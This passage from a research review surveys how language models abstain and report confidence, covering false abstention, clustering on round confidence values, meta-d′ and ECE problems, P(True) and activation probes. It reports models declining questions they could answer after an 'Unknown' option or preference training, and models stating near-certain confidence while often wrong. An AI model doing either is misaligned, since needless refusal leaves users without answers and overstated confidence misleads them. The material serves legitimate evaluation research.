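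In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the points for abstaining as well as the penalty for mistakes. In their prompt, they asked the models for a confidence figure, announced the points, and listed principles such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. They found that the announced reward for abstaining had the strongest effect on which questions the models answered. In Moon's prompts, *t* is also the reward for abstaining, yet raising it changed little. Moon suggests this is because offering a reward may matter more than its size.

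Kumaran and colleagues told the model to rate its confidence and compare the rating with a stated percentage, while Wang and colleagues gave a penalty that the model had to convert into a threshold. This difference in prompts might explain why GPT-4o responded and the models in RiskEval didn't. It can't be the whole explanation, because Moon's small models also received the threshold as a percentage. In a 2025 study that Moon cites, Wu, Tam and colleagues found that frontier models refused more multiple-choice questions as the stated penalty grew, even though they did not make the best choices.

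A model's ability probably matters too. The four frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as the threshold rose. Moon gave the four finished small models the same rule on similar questions, and none of them abstained detectably more at 0.9 than at 0.75. The evidence therefore suggests that stronger models respond somewhat to an explicit threshold, but less than the rule requires. Whether they respond to a penalty alone is still disputed.

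### Abstaining wrongly and failing to abstain

An abstention rate counts justified and unjustified abstentions together. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) separates them by asking each question about Arctic science twice, once with the right answer among the options and once with that answer replaced by a wrong one, so that abstaining is the only correct reply. Abstaining on the first version is called false abstention, and picking an option on the second is called false commitment. A model that always abstains gets every question right in the second version and none in the first.

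Open questions need a different method, because they have no list of options from which to remove the right answer. Zong and colleagues let the model answer or abstain, then asked it for a best guess whenever it abstained. If the guess was right, the model had withheld a right answer. These are their results for GPT-5 mini on PopQA:

| Prompt or method | Questions answered | Right answers withheld | Wrong answers given |
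|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 97% | 1% | 95% |
| Told to say "I don't know" if uncertain | 29% | 53% | 12% |
| Full I-CALM prompt | 56% | 19% | 36% |
| Outside threshold on stated confidence | 56% | 18% | 34% |

The last two columns are shares of all the model's right and wrong answers, including guesses. The simple "I don't know" instruction stopped most mistakes, but also more than half of the right answers. The same instruction reduced the share of questions answered to 70% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and to 0.2% for Llama 3 8B.

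The I-CALM prompt listed a score of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong answer and 0.4 for abstaining, so answering has the higher expected score only when the chance of being right is above 0.7. This prompt separated right from wrong answers better than the simple instruction did. For GPT-5 mini, applying an outside threshold to the model's stated confidence worked slightly better than the I-CALM prompt at the same number of questions answered, but the prompt did better on average across the three models.

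#### When an added option causes false abstention

*LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that adding an "Unknown" option to true/false questions made models abstain on problems they could solve, an effect it calls abstention inflation. The right answer often appeared in the models' written reasoning and in the activity of their middle layers, which suggests that the shift toward "Unknown" happens late in the models' processing. The effect appeared after instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. It was stronger on harder problems, and larger models may be less prone to it.

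GPT-4o behaved similarly in an earlier part of the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues. When it had to choose one of four answers, it got 63.7% of the questions right. When it could also abstain, it got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong, and declined 56.6%. Right answers fell by about 34 points and wrong answers by 23, so its accuracy on the questions it answered rose only to 69.1%. The prompt encouraged abstaining by warning that some questions might have no correct answer and that it was better to be safe, although every question had one.

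Training can greatly change how often a model chooses the "unsure" option. *What the Abstention Option Measures* (2026) added "Cannot be determined" to questions that all had a right answer. On a set of school science questions, the original 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2 model chose it 7.1% of the time, and its accuracy did not fall. A variant trained with preference optimization, which teaches a model to favour some replies over others, chose it 86.5% of the time, and its accuracy fell by 49 points. These figures come from one run per model, but a difference this large is unlikely to be noise.

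Adding an "unsure" option can also change a model's answers to questions where it doesn't choose that option. *Second Guess* (Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) added "I don't know" to multiple-choice questions for four small models. On one set of 100 difficult questions, a Qwen model moved only two of its wrong answers to "I don't know" but changed 21 others to a different option.

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal used this instability to test confidence, discarding every answer that changed when "I don't know" was added. Averaged over all the models and question sets, this cut wrong answers from 40% of questions to 20%, but it also discarded right answers to about 9% of questions. They inserted "I don't know" at a random position, which could shift the other options, so some answers may have changed because of the new order rather than the new option.

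#### When no option is right

Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, tested whether models would commit to an answer when none was correct. The researchers removed the right answer from mathematics questions with ten options, and the prompt explicitly told the models to abstain if no option was valid. To exclude questions that a model couldn't solve, they looked separately at those it had answered correctly in every run of the original test. Even on these, GPT-5 chose a wrong option 10% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 19% and GPT-4.1 nano 45%.

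Gemini 3 Flash chose a wrong option on 31% of the questions it had solved when the prompt described only the scoring, and on 9% when the prompt also mentioned that there might be no valid option. Changing the penalty from half a point to two points made almost no difference for any model.

However, this is weak evidence that models ignore stakes. A right answer earned four points, so those penalties raised the break-even confidence only from 11% to 33%. A model that mistakenly gave one of the remaining options a 50% chance of being right should have chosen it at every penalty.

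Similar failures occur with images. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (Atabuzzaman, Alomari and Thomas, 2026) found that when none of the descriptions was correct, models chose "None of the Above" only 3% to 33.5% of the time. Reasoning before answering may help. In *CLEAR* (2026), which tested 17 models on medical questions, it improved how most models handled abstention, and by more than it improved their accuracy.

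Reducing false answers often increases false abstentions. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026), adding a "none" option lowered the rate of false answers for all 11 models but raised the rate of false abstentions for 10 of them.

### A ranking that survived the third option

A forced choice can still give an accurate result if the tester wants to know which of two things a model favours. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) studied which sources models trust when two sources conflict. It gave 13 open models pairs of tables from invented sources that disagreed about one fact, such as the nationality of a fictional person, and the models had to choose between the two versions. To remove any preference for the answer itself, the study measured how much naming the sources changed each answer's probability. In general, the models favoured government sources over newspapers,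 and newspapers over individuals and social media users.

The models could not determine which table was right, so they may have produced this ranking only because they had to choose. Schuster and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a third option, "Can't be answered", and varied the order of the tables and options. Eleven of the 13 models ranked the sources as before, and all 13 still had consistent rankings, with no model preferring source A to B, B to C and C to A.

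Some models could easily keep their ranking because they barely used the third option. OLMo 2 32B, for example, gave it an average probability of only 0.2%. The result is more informative for the larger Qwen2.5 models and Llama 3.1 70B. These four models gave the option between 30% and 59% when the tables named no sources, and at least two of them kept their ranking, since only two models in total changed theirs. Even so, the two-option test could not show how reluctant some of the four were to choose. Qwen2.5 32B put more probability on "Can't be answered" than on the two competing facts combined.

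## How models use numerical confidence scales

An "unsure" option can show that a model has doubts, but not how strong they are. A confidence scale can show both. A scale from 0 to 100 permits 101 answers, but it gives more detail than a shorter scale only if models use many of those answers.

Dai and Wang tested this with 1,000 general-knowledge questions from MMLU, 1,319 math problems from GSM8K and 817 questions about misconceptions from TruthfulQA. In each prompt, they asked for confidence as a whole number and explained that the bottom of the scale meant no confidence and the top meant absolute certainty.

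### Clustering on round numbers

On the 0–100 scale, all six main models relied on a few favourite values:

| Model | Commonest value | Share of reports | Accuracy at that value | Share of the three commonest values | Distinct values used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42.1% | 85% | 85.3% | 21 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 | 35.6% | 79% | 78.2% | 28 |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51.2% | 83% | 88.6% | 19 |
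| Llama 4 Scout | 90 | 38.9% | 76% | 81.5% | 24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68.4% | 79% | 92.1% | 17 |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 55.8% | 71% | 90.3% | 15 |

Gemini gave a confidence of 100, meaning absolute certainty, on more than two thirds of the questions and got 79% of those right. Its accuracy on all the questions was 78%, so a user could infer almost nothing from a score of 100.

This result is hard to reconcile with the AUROC of 0.79 that Dai and Wang give for Gemini. So many of Gemini's right and wrong answers tie at 100 that its AUROC could not exceed about 0.64 on any of the three question sets, even if its other reports ranked the answers perfectly. The entropy figures mentioned earlier are also inconsistent. GPT-5.2 used each confidence value on at most 42.1% of the questions. The entropy must therefore be at least 1.47 bits, which is what two values at 42.1% and a third at 15.8% would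 give, but the paper reports 1.42. Some of these figures must be wrong, so small differences elsewhere in the paper deserve caution.

*A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (2024) had already described the same clustering independently. It noted that models mostly state confidence between 80% and 100%, often in multiples of five.

Dai and Wang suggest that models favour round numbers because those numbers are common in training text. As evidence, they report that when Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B were about to give their confidence, multiples of five held over 92% of the probability among the most likely tokens. This shows that the preference exists before the model picks a number, but not where it comes from. A model that can only roughly estimate its own accuracy might also round, as people do.

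### What meta-d′ measures

To compare scales, a tester needs to know how well the confidence reports separate right answers from wrong ones. AUROC measures this, but it also tends to rise when the task gets easier. Meta-d′, a measure used by psychologists who study metacognition (the ability to judge one's own thinking), is meant to correct for that effect. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, considered it the best measure available.

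Meta-d′ applies to tasks with two possible answers, such as "true" and "false". In such a task, d′ is the number of standard deviations between the average evidence for true statements and the average for false ones. The further the evidence is from the observer's criterion, the less likely a mistake is, so an ideal observer would base its confidence on that distance.

If d′ is zero, every right answer is a lucky guess, so confidence ratings cannot separate right answers from wrong ones. For any higher d′, the theory predicts how well an ideal observer's confidence would separate them. Meta-d′ reverses this calculation. It is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the confidence ratings that the real observer gave.

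Suppose an observer has a d′ of 2, no bias toward either answer, and high confidence in 59% of its right answers. An ideal observer like this would have high confidence in only 14% of its wrong answers. If the real observer has high confidence in 36% of them, it matches an ideal observer with a d′ of 1, so its meta-d′ is 1. The efficiency ratio is:

meta-d′ / d′ = 1 / 2 = 0.5

A ratio of 1 means the confidence ratings reflect all the evidence behind the answers. At 0.5, half of that evidence is lost before the observer rates its confidence.

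### How Dai and Wang calculate it

Dai and Wang first convert every report to a number from 0 to 1. For a report c on a scale from l to u, this is (c − l)/(u − l). They count a report as "high" if the result is above a cut, for which they use 0.9 and 0.95, and then calculate:

meta-d′ = z(H₂) − z(F₂)

H₂ is the share of right answers with high confidence, and F₂ is the share of wrong answers with high confidence.

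Fleming and Lau call this quantity "type 2 d′", distinguish it from meta-d′, and describe it as problematic. Type 2 d′ assumes that the evidence behind right answers and behind wrong answers follows two normal curves with the same spread. But if the evidence for true and false statements follows such curves, the evidence behind right and wrong answers does not.

The ideal observer in the example should have a meta-d′ of 2, but the formula gives 1.30. If the observer reported high confidence more often, on 82% of right answers and 42% of wrong ones, the formula would give 1.12. If it reported high confidence much less often, the result could be 1.50. Its knowledge is the same in all three cases, so the formula partly measures how readily an observer claims high confidence, which meta-d′ is supposed to exclude.

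Dai and Wang also calculate d′, the other half of the ratio, in an unusual way. A standard d′ comes from the answers to a two-choice task, but they use the confidence reports again, with a cut at what they call the model's own decision criterion. Their questions have several options or none, so they don't provide a standard d′. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, argues that meta-d′ is not well defined for open questions for this reason. Cacioli also warns that a ratio doesn't measure efficiency if both halves come from the same confidence data. It is safer to read Dai and Wang's ratios as a rough index of how well confidence separates right from wrong answers.

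The method also splits every scale into two categories at a single cut before scoring it, so finer distinctions below the cut can't improve a longer scale's score. Dai and Wang acknowledge that a full ROC curve would be more informative.

### Comparing scale lengths

For this comparison, Dai and Wang added a seventh model, Llama 3 8B. These are the efficiency ratios, averaged over the three question sets:

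| Model | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–20 | 0–50 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

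Every model had its highest meta-d′ on the 0–20 scale and its lowest on the 0–5 scale. GPT-5.2, for example, had a meta-d′ of 1.68 on 0–5, 1.92 on 0–20 and 1.84 on 0–100. The advantage of 0–20 over 0–100 was statistically significant for every model. Answer accuracy changed by less than one percentage point between scales, so the differences in meta-d′ come from the confidence reports.

The 0–10 and 0–100 scales performed about equally well, so the 90 additional values on the longer scale brought no clear benefit. Three models had a higher ratio on 0–10 and four on 0–100, with no difference larger than 0.03.

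Models also spread their answers more widely on the 0–20 scale. On MMLU, the share of GPT-5.2's reports that were multiples of five fell from 94.2% to 61.3%, and the reported entropy rose from 1.48 to 2.85 bits. The exact entropies are doubtful, but a rise this large suggests that the same model can give more varied answers on a shorter scale.

Dai and Wang also repeated the comparison between 0–20 and 0–100 on MMLU at temperatures of 0.3 and 1. The advantage of 0–20 stayed at 0.03 for GPT-5.2 and 0.07 for Llama 4 Maverick. For GPT-5.2, it was also 0.03 in two separate tests, one with an instruction to act as a careful forecaster and one with the meanings of the scale's two ends reversed. These checks make it less likely that one prompt produced the result. They don't address the problems with the measure, because they all use it.

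One of those problems is that the cut falls in a different place on each scale:

| Scale | "High" with a cut at 0.9 | "High" with a cut at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0–10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0–20 | 19–20 | 20 |
| 0–50 | 46–50 | 48–50 |
| 0–100 | 91–100 | 96–100 |

On the two shortest scales, a model's confidence counts as high only if it reports absolute certainty, so 9 out of 10 counts as low. On the 0–100 scale, 95 counts as high under one cutoff and low under the other. GPT-5.2 reported 95 more often than any other value, so the choice of cutoff changes how 42% of its answers on that scale are classified. Some of the 0–5 scale's apparent weakness could therefore be due to where the cutoff falls rather than to having too few categories.

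The shortest scale Dai and Wang tested had six values, so their study does not compare binary with graded answers. Extending the trend from 0–20 down to two points would also be risky, given how the cut affects the short scales.

Another study, *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026), suggests that short scales can work well. It used the standard method on tasks with two possible answers. GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether the word "the" was missing. They then rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The efficiency ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90, so the ratings captured much of the available evidence. In one case, Mistral essentially used only two of the five points. The study did not vary the scale, so a longer one might have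 done better.

### Raised lower bounds and irregular ranges

A model that treats a scale as a set of relative positions should adapt when the ends move. If 60 means no confidence and 100 means certainty, a model that would report 80 on the ordinary scale should report 60 + 0.8 × 40 = 92. Dai and Wang tested several such changes, with these effects on the efficiency ratio:

| Model | 0–100 | 20–100 | 40–100 | 60–100 | 0–97 | 0–73 | 3–38 |
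|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.40 |

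Raising the scale's lower bound to 20 made little difference, but raising it to 60 reduced every model's ratio by at least 0.16. The models did not spread their reports over the 60–100 range. The middle 90% of GPT-5.2's reports covered about 12 points on the 0–100 scale but only about three on the 60–100 scale.

The cutoff for high confidence may have contributed to this drop. A cutoff of 0.9 corresponds to 90 on the ordinary scale but 96 on the 60–100 scale, so a model that reported 95 on both would count as highly confident only on the ordinary scale. The cutoff probably isn't the whole explanation, because GPT-5.2's expected calibration error (ECE), which doesn't depend on it, doubled from 0.08 to 0.16.

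Irregular ranges weakened the preference for round numbers but did not remove it. On the 0–73 scale, multiples of five make up about a fifth of the possible values, but they accounted for 71% to 83% of the reports, depending on the model. Two other ranges of similar width, 7–79 and 14–86, gave nearly the same results. On the 3–38 scale, 9% to 21% of the reports were clearly outside the permitted range.

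Changing the top of the scale from 100 to 97 lowered every model's ratio by 0.02. Dai and Wang take this as evidence that models have a strong bias toward 100. The effect is small, but the results as a whole give testers little reason to choose an unfamiliar range.

### Why ECE becomes unstable

ECE depends on which answers share a bin. Suppose a model answers 200 questions, reporting 90% confidence on half of them and 100% on the other half, and gets 95 right in each half. If one bin contains both values, average confidence and accuracy are both 95%, so:

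ECE = |0.95 − 0.95| = 0

If the two values fall in different bins:

ECE = 0.5 × |0.95 − 0.90| + 0.5 × |0.95 − 1.00| = 0.05

With ten bins of equal width, 90% falls exactly on the boundary between two bins. The model looks perfectly calibrated if the software puts that value in one bin, and off by five percentage points if it uses the other.

The errors in the first calculation cancel because the model is underconfident at 90 and overconfident at 100. If it were overconfident at both values, combining them would not change the ECE. Clustering makes the problem worse because moving one bin boundary can move half the answers at once. If the reports were spread over many values, moving a boundary would move only a few answers.

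Dai and Wang calculated ECE on MMLU with different numbers of equal-width bins:

| Model and scale | 10 bins | 15 bins | 20 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, 0–100 | 0.082 | 0.095 | 0.102 |
| GPT-5.2, 0–20 | 0.051 | 0.054 | 0.058 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, 0–100 | 0.115 | 0.132 | 0.145 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, 0–20 | 0.082 | 0.085 | 0.089 |

The 0–20 scale has the lower ECE in every column. But when Dai and Wang used ten bins with equal numbers of answers, its advantage almost disappeared. GPT-5.2's ECE was then 0.051 on 0–100 and 0.048 on 0–20, and Maverick's was 0.078 and 0.075. The shorter scale's better calibration may therefore come largely from the binning. Equal-sized bins are also hard to form when 42% of the reports are identical, because a tester must either divide the identical reports arbitrarily or let the bins become unequal.

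#### What to report beside ECE

Each model used at most 28 confidence values, so a tester can list every value with the number of answers that received it and the accuracy of those answers. This needs no bins and shows where the model is overconfident, although the accuracy estimates for rarely used values will be unreliable. The Brier score and AUROC don't depend on bins either.

*On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs* (Yang, Tsai and Yamada, 2024) reports the variance of models' confidence scores and the number of distinct values among them. It also uses a version of expected calibration error (ECE) that averages over nearby confidence values instead of grouping them into bins.

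Cacioli recommends a measure of how much the confidence reports reduce the uncertainty about which answers are right:

normalized information = I(correct; confidence) / H(correct)

H(correct) is the entropy of the right and wrong outcomes, and I is the average reduction in that entropy once the tester knows the confidence. Models A and B from the earlier example are both 79% accurate, which gives an entropy of 0.74 bits. Knowing model A's confidence reduces this to 0.57, so its score is 0.17 / 0.74, or about 0.23. Model B always reports 95%, so its score is zero. The measure works with any number of answer options. Small samples inflate it, and Cacioli corrects for this by comparing the result with randomly shuffled data.

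All these measures also depend on accurate marking. Cacioli's original scoring program missed many right answers that appeared inside longer sentences. After Cacioli corrected it, the model whose confidence had seemed most informative fell from first to third of four.

For tests with only two possible answers, the standard efficiency ratio is still a reasonable choice. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* found no alternative that clearly outperformed it. The ratio is most useful for comparing models or tasks that differ in difficulty. For example, Servajean and Servajean found that DeepSeek had a higher AUROC on the sentiment task than Mistral had on the speech-or-writing task, but a lower efficiency ratio. Correcting for difficulty matters less when comparing scales on the same questions, as long as accuracy stays the same.

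### Decimals, words and the wording of the request

There is less evidence on whether models should give confidence as a decimal or a whole number. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) tried 0–1 and 0–100 scales with models that grade text, and kept 0–100 when varying the wording. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) tested the stability of stated confidence under seven versions of the request, including scales of 0–1, 0–10 and 0–100% and answers in words. Its stability score was 0.913 when the request for confidence changed and 0.986 when the request for the answer changed. The 0.913 score doesn't isolate the effect of scale length, because some versions changed the scale and others changed the term, such as "certainty" for "confidence".

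The wording of the prompt may matter as much as the numbers on the scale. Yang and colleagues compared 17 prompts on 11 models, the newest being GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Small models did best when the prompt only asked for the probability that the answer was correct, and worse when it included examples. Larger models did best with a prompt that asked for a probability, explained what it should reflect and gave five examples. With this prompt, their confidence differed from their accuracy by an average of seven percentage points.

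Testers also have to convert confidence expressed in words into numbers to measure calibration, which can distort the result. Yang and colleagues used a scale from "very low" to "very high" and gave these labels the values 0.1 and 0.9. With these values, a model that was right 98% of the time when it answered "very high" would appear underconfident by eight percentage points. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) describes other methods, such as fitting the values to a small set of graded answers or having another model interpret each phrase in context.

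Using the values that people give to probability words, such as "unlikely", to convert a model's words into numbers may not work. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that models rank these words in much the same order as people do, but assign them higher probabilities. If a model uses "unlikely" for a 30% chance and the tester's table, based on human judgments, lists it as 20%, the model will seem less confident in a claim than it is.

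None of these other studies tested a 0–20 scale. The finding that longer scales add little information is consistent with models' widespread clustering on round numbers, but the evidence for a 0–20 scale in particular still comes from Dai and Wang's experiment.

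## Stated confidence, token probabilities and the decision to answer

A tester can get a degree of belief from a yes-or-no question by reading the token probabilities of "yes" and "no". The model doesn't have to write a number, so its tendency to write round numbers doesn't affect the result. But these probabilities may not measure the same thing as the confidence the model states.

### How P(True) works

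Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, introduced P(True), which extends this method to open questions. They used Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. The procedure has three steps:

1. The model answers a question in its own words.
2. A new prompt shows the question with the proposed answer, and asks whether that answer is "(A) True" or "(B) False".
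3. The tester reads the probabilities of A and B and divides the probability of A by their sum.

Kadavath and colleagues first tried replacing one option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the above", to find out whether models could judge each answer on its own merits. This made both accuracy and calibration worse, and even the largest model chose the new option too rarely. Asking models whether a proposed answer was true or false worked better. When the proposed answers came from existing multiple-choice tests, the largest model was well calibrated except near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident.

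Models had more difficulty judging their own answers, probably because a model's wrong answers are ones it already rates as plausible. When the prompt contained no worked examples, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Adding examples mainly improved calibration and did less to separate right answers from wrong ones. Showing the model five of its own attempts at a question before asking about one of them also helped, though less for long answers such as computer programs. Answers with a P(True) above 50% were right much more often than answers in general.

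### Correcting for option order

The prompt always listed "True" first and labeled it A, so a bias toward the first option or the letter A would raise P(True) for every answer. A tester can check for this by asking again with "False" first.

Suppose P(True) is 0.80 when "True" is listed first and 0.50 when it is listed second. The odds of "True" are then 4 to 1 and 1 to 1. If position multiplies the odds by some factor in one order and divides them by the same factor in the other, the corrected odds are √(4 × 1) = 2, or 2 to 1, so the corrected P(True) is 2/3.

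If the pull is equally strong on every question, it doesn't change the ranking of the answers, so the AUROC stays the same. But it makes the model look more confident than it is and pushes more answers above any fixed threshold. If the pull varies from question to question, the ranking changes too.

Recent evidence on option order comes from ordinary answers rather than P(True). *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), a study of how models respond to pressure from users, found mostly small order effects, except in GPT-5 mini, which shifted by up to 23 percentage points toward the last option in yes/no questions. In *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026), combining each order with its reverse cut the share of four-option questions whose answer depended on the order by about ten percentage points. However, *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026) found that order sensitivity can fall without any gain in accuracy.

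### Recalibrating on questions with known answers

Chat models often put nearly all their probability on one option. Temperature scaling, a common correction, divides the log-odds by a constant T:

adjusted P(True) = σ(x / T), where x = ln(P(True) / (1 − P(True)))

Here σ is the logistic function from the earlier section on bias. With T = 2.5, a P(True) of 0.99 becomes 0.86. In three tests, Kadavath and colleagues found that T = 2.5 largely corrected the multiple-choice probabilities of a model trained on human feedback.

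To choose T, a tester needs questions with known answers, preferably separate from the test questions. The adjustment may not suit other material, as Moon found when using P(True) as an outside threshold. Temperature scaling also can't reorder P(True) values, so a wrong answer that has a higher P(True) than a right one will still have a higher one afterwards.

### When the probabilities are unavailable

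Anyone running an open model can read its token probabilities, but for a closed model the company decides whether to provide them. According to users of its developer forum, OpenAI generally doesn't provide them for its reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. One user, in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". Another, in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, says this has been true since o1-preview. However, a user in *GPT-5.1/5.2* obtained the probabilities with reasoning turned off, though not when the reply had to follow a fixed data format.

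Reasoning also makes the probabilities harder to interpret. A model may compare several answers in its written reasoning and settle on one before giving its final answer. The probability of the answer token is then close to 1, even if the model was uncertain earlier. For many current models, testers therefore have to rely on stated confidence, so they need to know what it measures.

### A confidence rating, then a decision

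*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) compared stated confidence with whether the answer was right and whether the model later chose to give it to a user. In the main experiment, Gemma 3, Gemma 4, GPT-4o and Qwen3-235B, all without reasoning, answered four-option factual questions from SimpleQA and ten-option science and mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro.

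After the model answered each question, a separate prompt showed it the answer and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The model chose one of ten labeled classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", or gave a whole number from 0 to 100. These prompts did not mention abstaining. A later prompt showed the model the question and its answer again and asked it to either abstain or commit to the answer, which would then be sent to a fictitious user.

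Kumaran also recorded the probability of the option the model picked, after temperature scaling on separate questions. This probability comes from the original choice among four or ten options, so it differs from P(True), which comes from asking the model whether an answer is correct. P(True) might behave more like the ratings because it uses a similar prompt, but the experiment did not test P(True).

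Token probabilities separated right from wrong answers better than the models' stated confidence. Across the four models and two question sets, AUROC was 0.62 to 0.80 for token probabilities, 0.53 to 0.65 for class ratings and 0.51 to 0.68 for numerical ratings. Gemma 4's numerical ratings on MMLU-Pro were useless for this purpose because 98.6% of them were 100.

### The decision–truth gap

Kumaran then calculated a second AUROC for each measure. This is the chance that a randomly chosen answer to which the model commits has higher confidence than a randomly chosen one on which it abstains. The decision–truth gap is the difference:

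decision–truth gap = AUROC for the decision − AUROC for correctness

A positive gap means that confidence predicts what the model will do with its answer better than it predicts whether the answer is right. In this table of the SimpleQA results, each cell gives the AUROC for correctness and then for the decision:

| Model | Class rating | Number from 0 to 100 | Token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
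| Gemma 3 27B | 0.56 / 0.79 | 0.55 / 0.78 | 0.62 / 0.77 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.53 / 0.80 | 0.51 / 0.61 | 0.66 / 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 0.59 / 0.71 | 0.61 / 0.84 | 0.74 / 0.84 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.56 / 0.65 | 0.63 / 0.88 | 0.73 / 0.67 |

With MMLU-Pro included, the gap for class ratings ranged from 0.05 to 0.26. The gap for token probabilities ranged from −0.06 to 0.14, with a median of about 0.02.

Stated confidence doesn't always predict the decision better than token probabilities do. For GPT-4o, the stated number and the token probability predicted it equally well, and for Gemma 3 all three measures were close. For both models, token probabilities have a smaller gap because they predict correctness better.

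The pattern also appeared in four reasoning models, on four sets of questions. Class ratings had a positive gap in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, with a median of 0.16. Token probabilities were less useful here. Kumaran could obtain them in only seven combinations, mostly by cutting the reasoning off near its end and asking for the current answer. In four of those seven, class ratings separated right from wrong answers better than token probabilities did. Stated confidence may therefore be the best available guide to a reasoning model's accuracy, even though it predicts the model's next decision better than it predicts accuracy.

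### A noisy estimate or a readiness to commit

A positive gap could arise even if stated confidence were a sincere estimate of correctness, because the model could be deciding whether to answer by applying a threshold to an imperfect estimate. Take the ten answers from the first section, five at 90% confidence with four right and five at 60% with two right. The AUROC for correctness was 0.71. If the model commits to every answer at 90% and abstains on every answer at 60%, the AUROC for the decision is 1, so the gap is 0.29.

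Kumaran's alternative is that stated confidence has an additional component, a readiness to commit that is unrelated to correctness. To look for it, Kumaran used token probability as a stand-in for the model's evidence about the answer, and fitted a straight line:

stated confidence = a + b × token probability + residual

The residual is the part of stated confidence that token probability doesn't predict. For class ratings, its median AUROC was 0.64 for the decision to answer but only 0.49 for correctness, which is no better than chance. In several cases, answers with a lower residual were more often correct. This is good evidence that the ratings add little information about correctness beyond what the token probabilities provide. The reverse calculation, which removed the ratings from the token probabilities, left an AUROC of 0.69 for correctness and 0.63 for the decision.

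Kumaran argues that the residual of a noisy but truthful estimate would predict neither the decision to answer nor correctness, so the results support a separate readiness to commit. But such a residual would fail to predict the decision only if the noise affected the rating and not the decision. Suppose two answers both have a token probability of 70%, but noise leads the model to rate one at 80% and the other at 60%, and it abstains when its rating is below 70%. The residuals are then +10 and −10 points. They predict the decision perfectly but don't predict correctness, even though both ratings are truthful estimates.

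The residual analysis therefore rules out noise that arises only when the model writes down its rating, but not a mistaken self-assessment that affects both the rating and the decision. Because the two came from separate prompts, any such mistake must be a consistent response to the question and answer rather than a random one.

### Evidence from inside the models

Kumaran next looked at activations, the internal values that a model computes as it processes text. In Gemma 4, these were taken just after the answer, before any mention of abstaining. A linear probe, which is a simple classifier, used them to predict whether the model would later abstain, with an AUROC of 0.94. Another probe predicted whether the answer was correct, with an AUROC of only 0.66. The AUROCs for Gemma 3 were similar, at 0.95 and 0.64.

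Gemma 4's figures were 0.68 and 0.53 at the end of the question, before it answered. Most of the information about the decision therefore appears once the model has an answer to assess. The two probes also used almost unrelated directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.01 (1 would mean identical directions).

These results show that much of the decision is predictable before the model receives the instruction to decide. They are weaker evidence that the internal state isn't a belief about correctness. Even if a model committed only to answers it believed, its decisions would be easier to predict than its accuracy, because the decisions depend on the model's own processing, while accuracy also depends on facts the model may have wrong.

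To test whether the state affects the decision, Kumaran altered Gemma 4's activations directly. The method, called activation steering, works like this:

1. Average the activations for the 100 answers with the highest class ratings, and subtract the average for the 100 with the lowest. The result is a direction that represents stated confidence.
2. Find a direction for token probability in the same way, and remove the part that the two directions share.
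3. Add or subtract what remains while the model is choosing between committing and abstaining, on 200 other questions.

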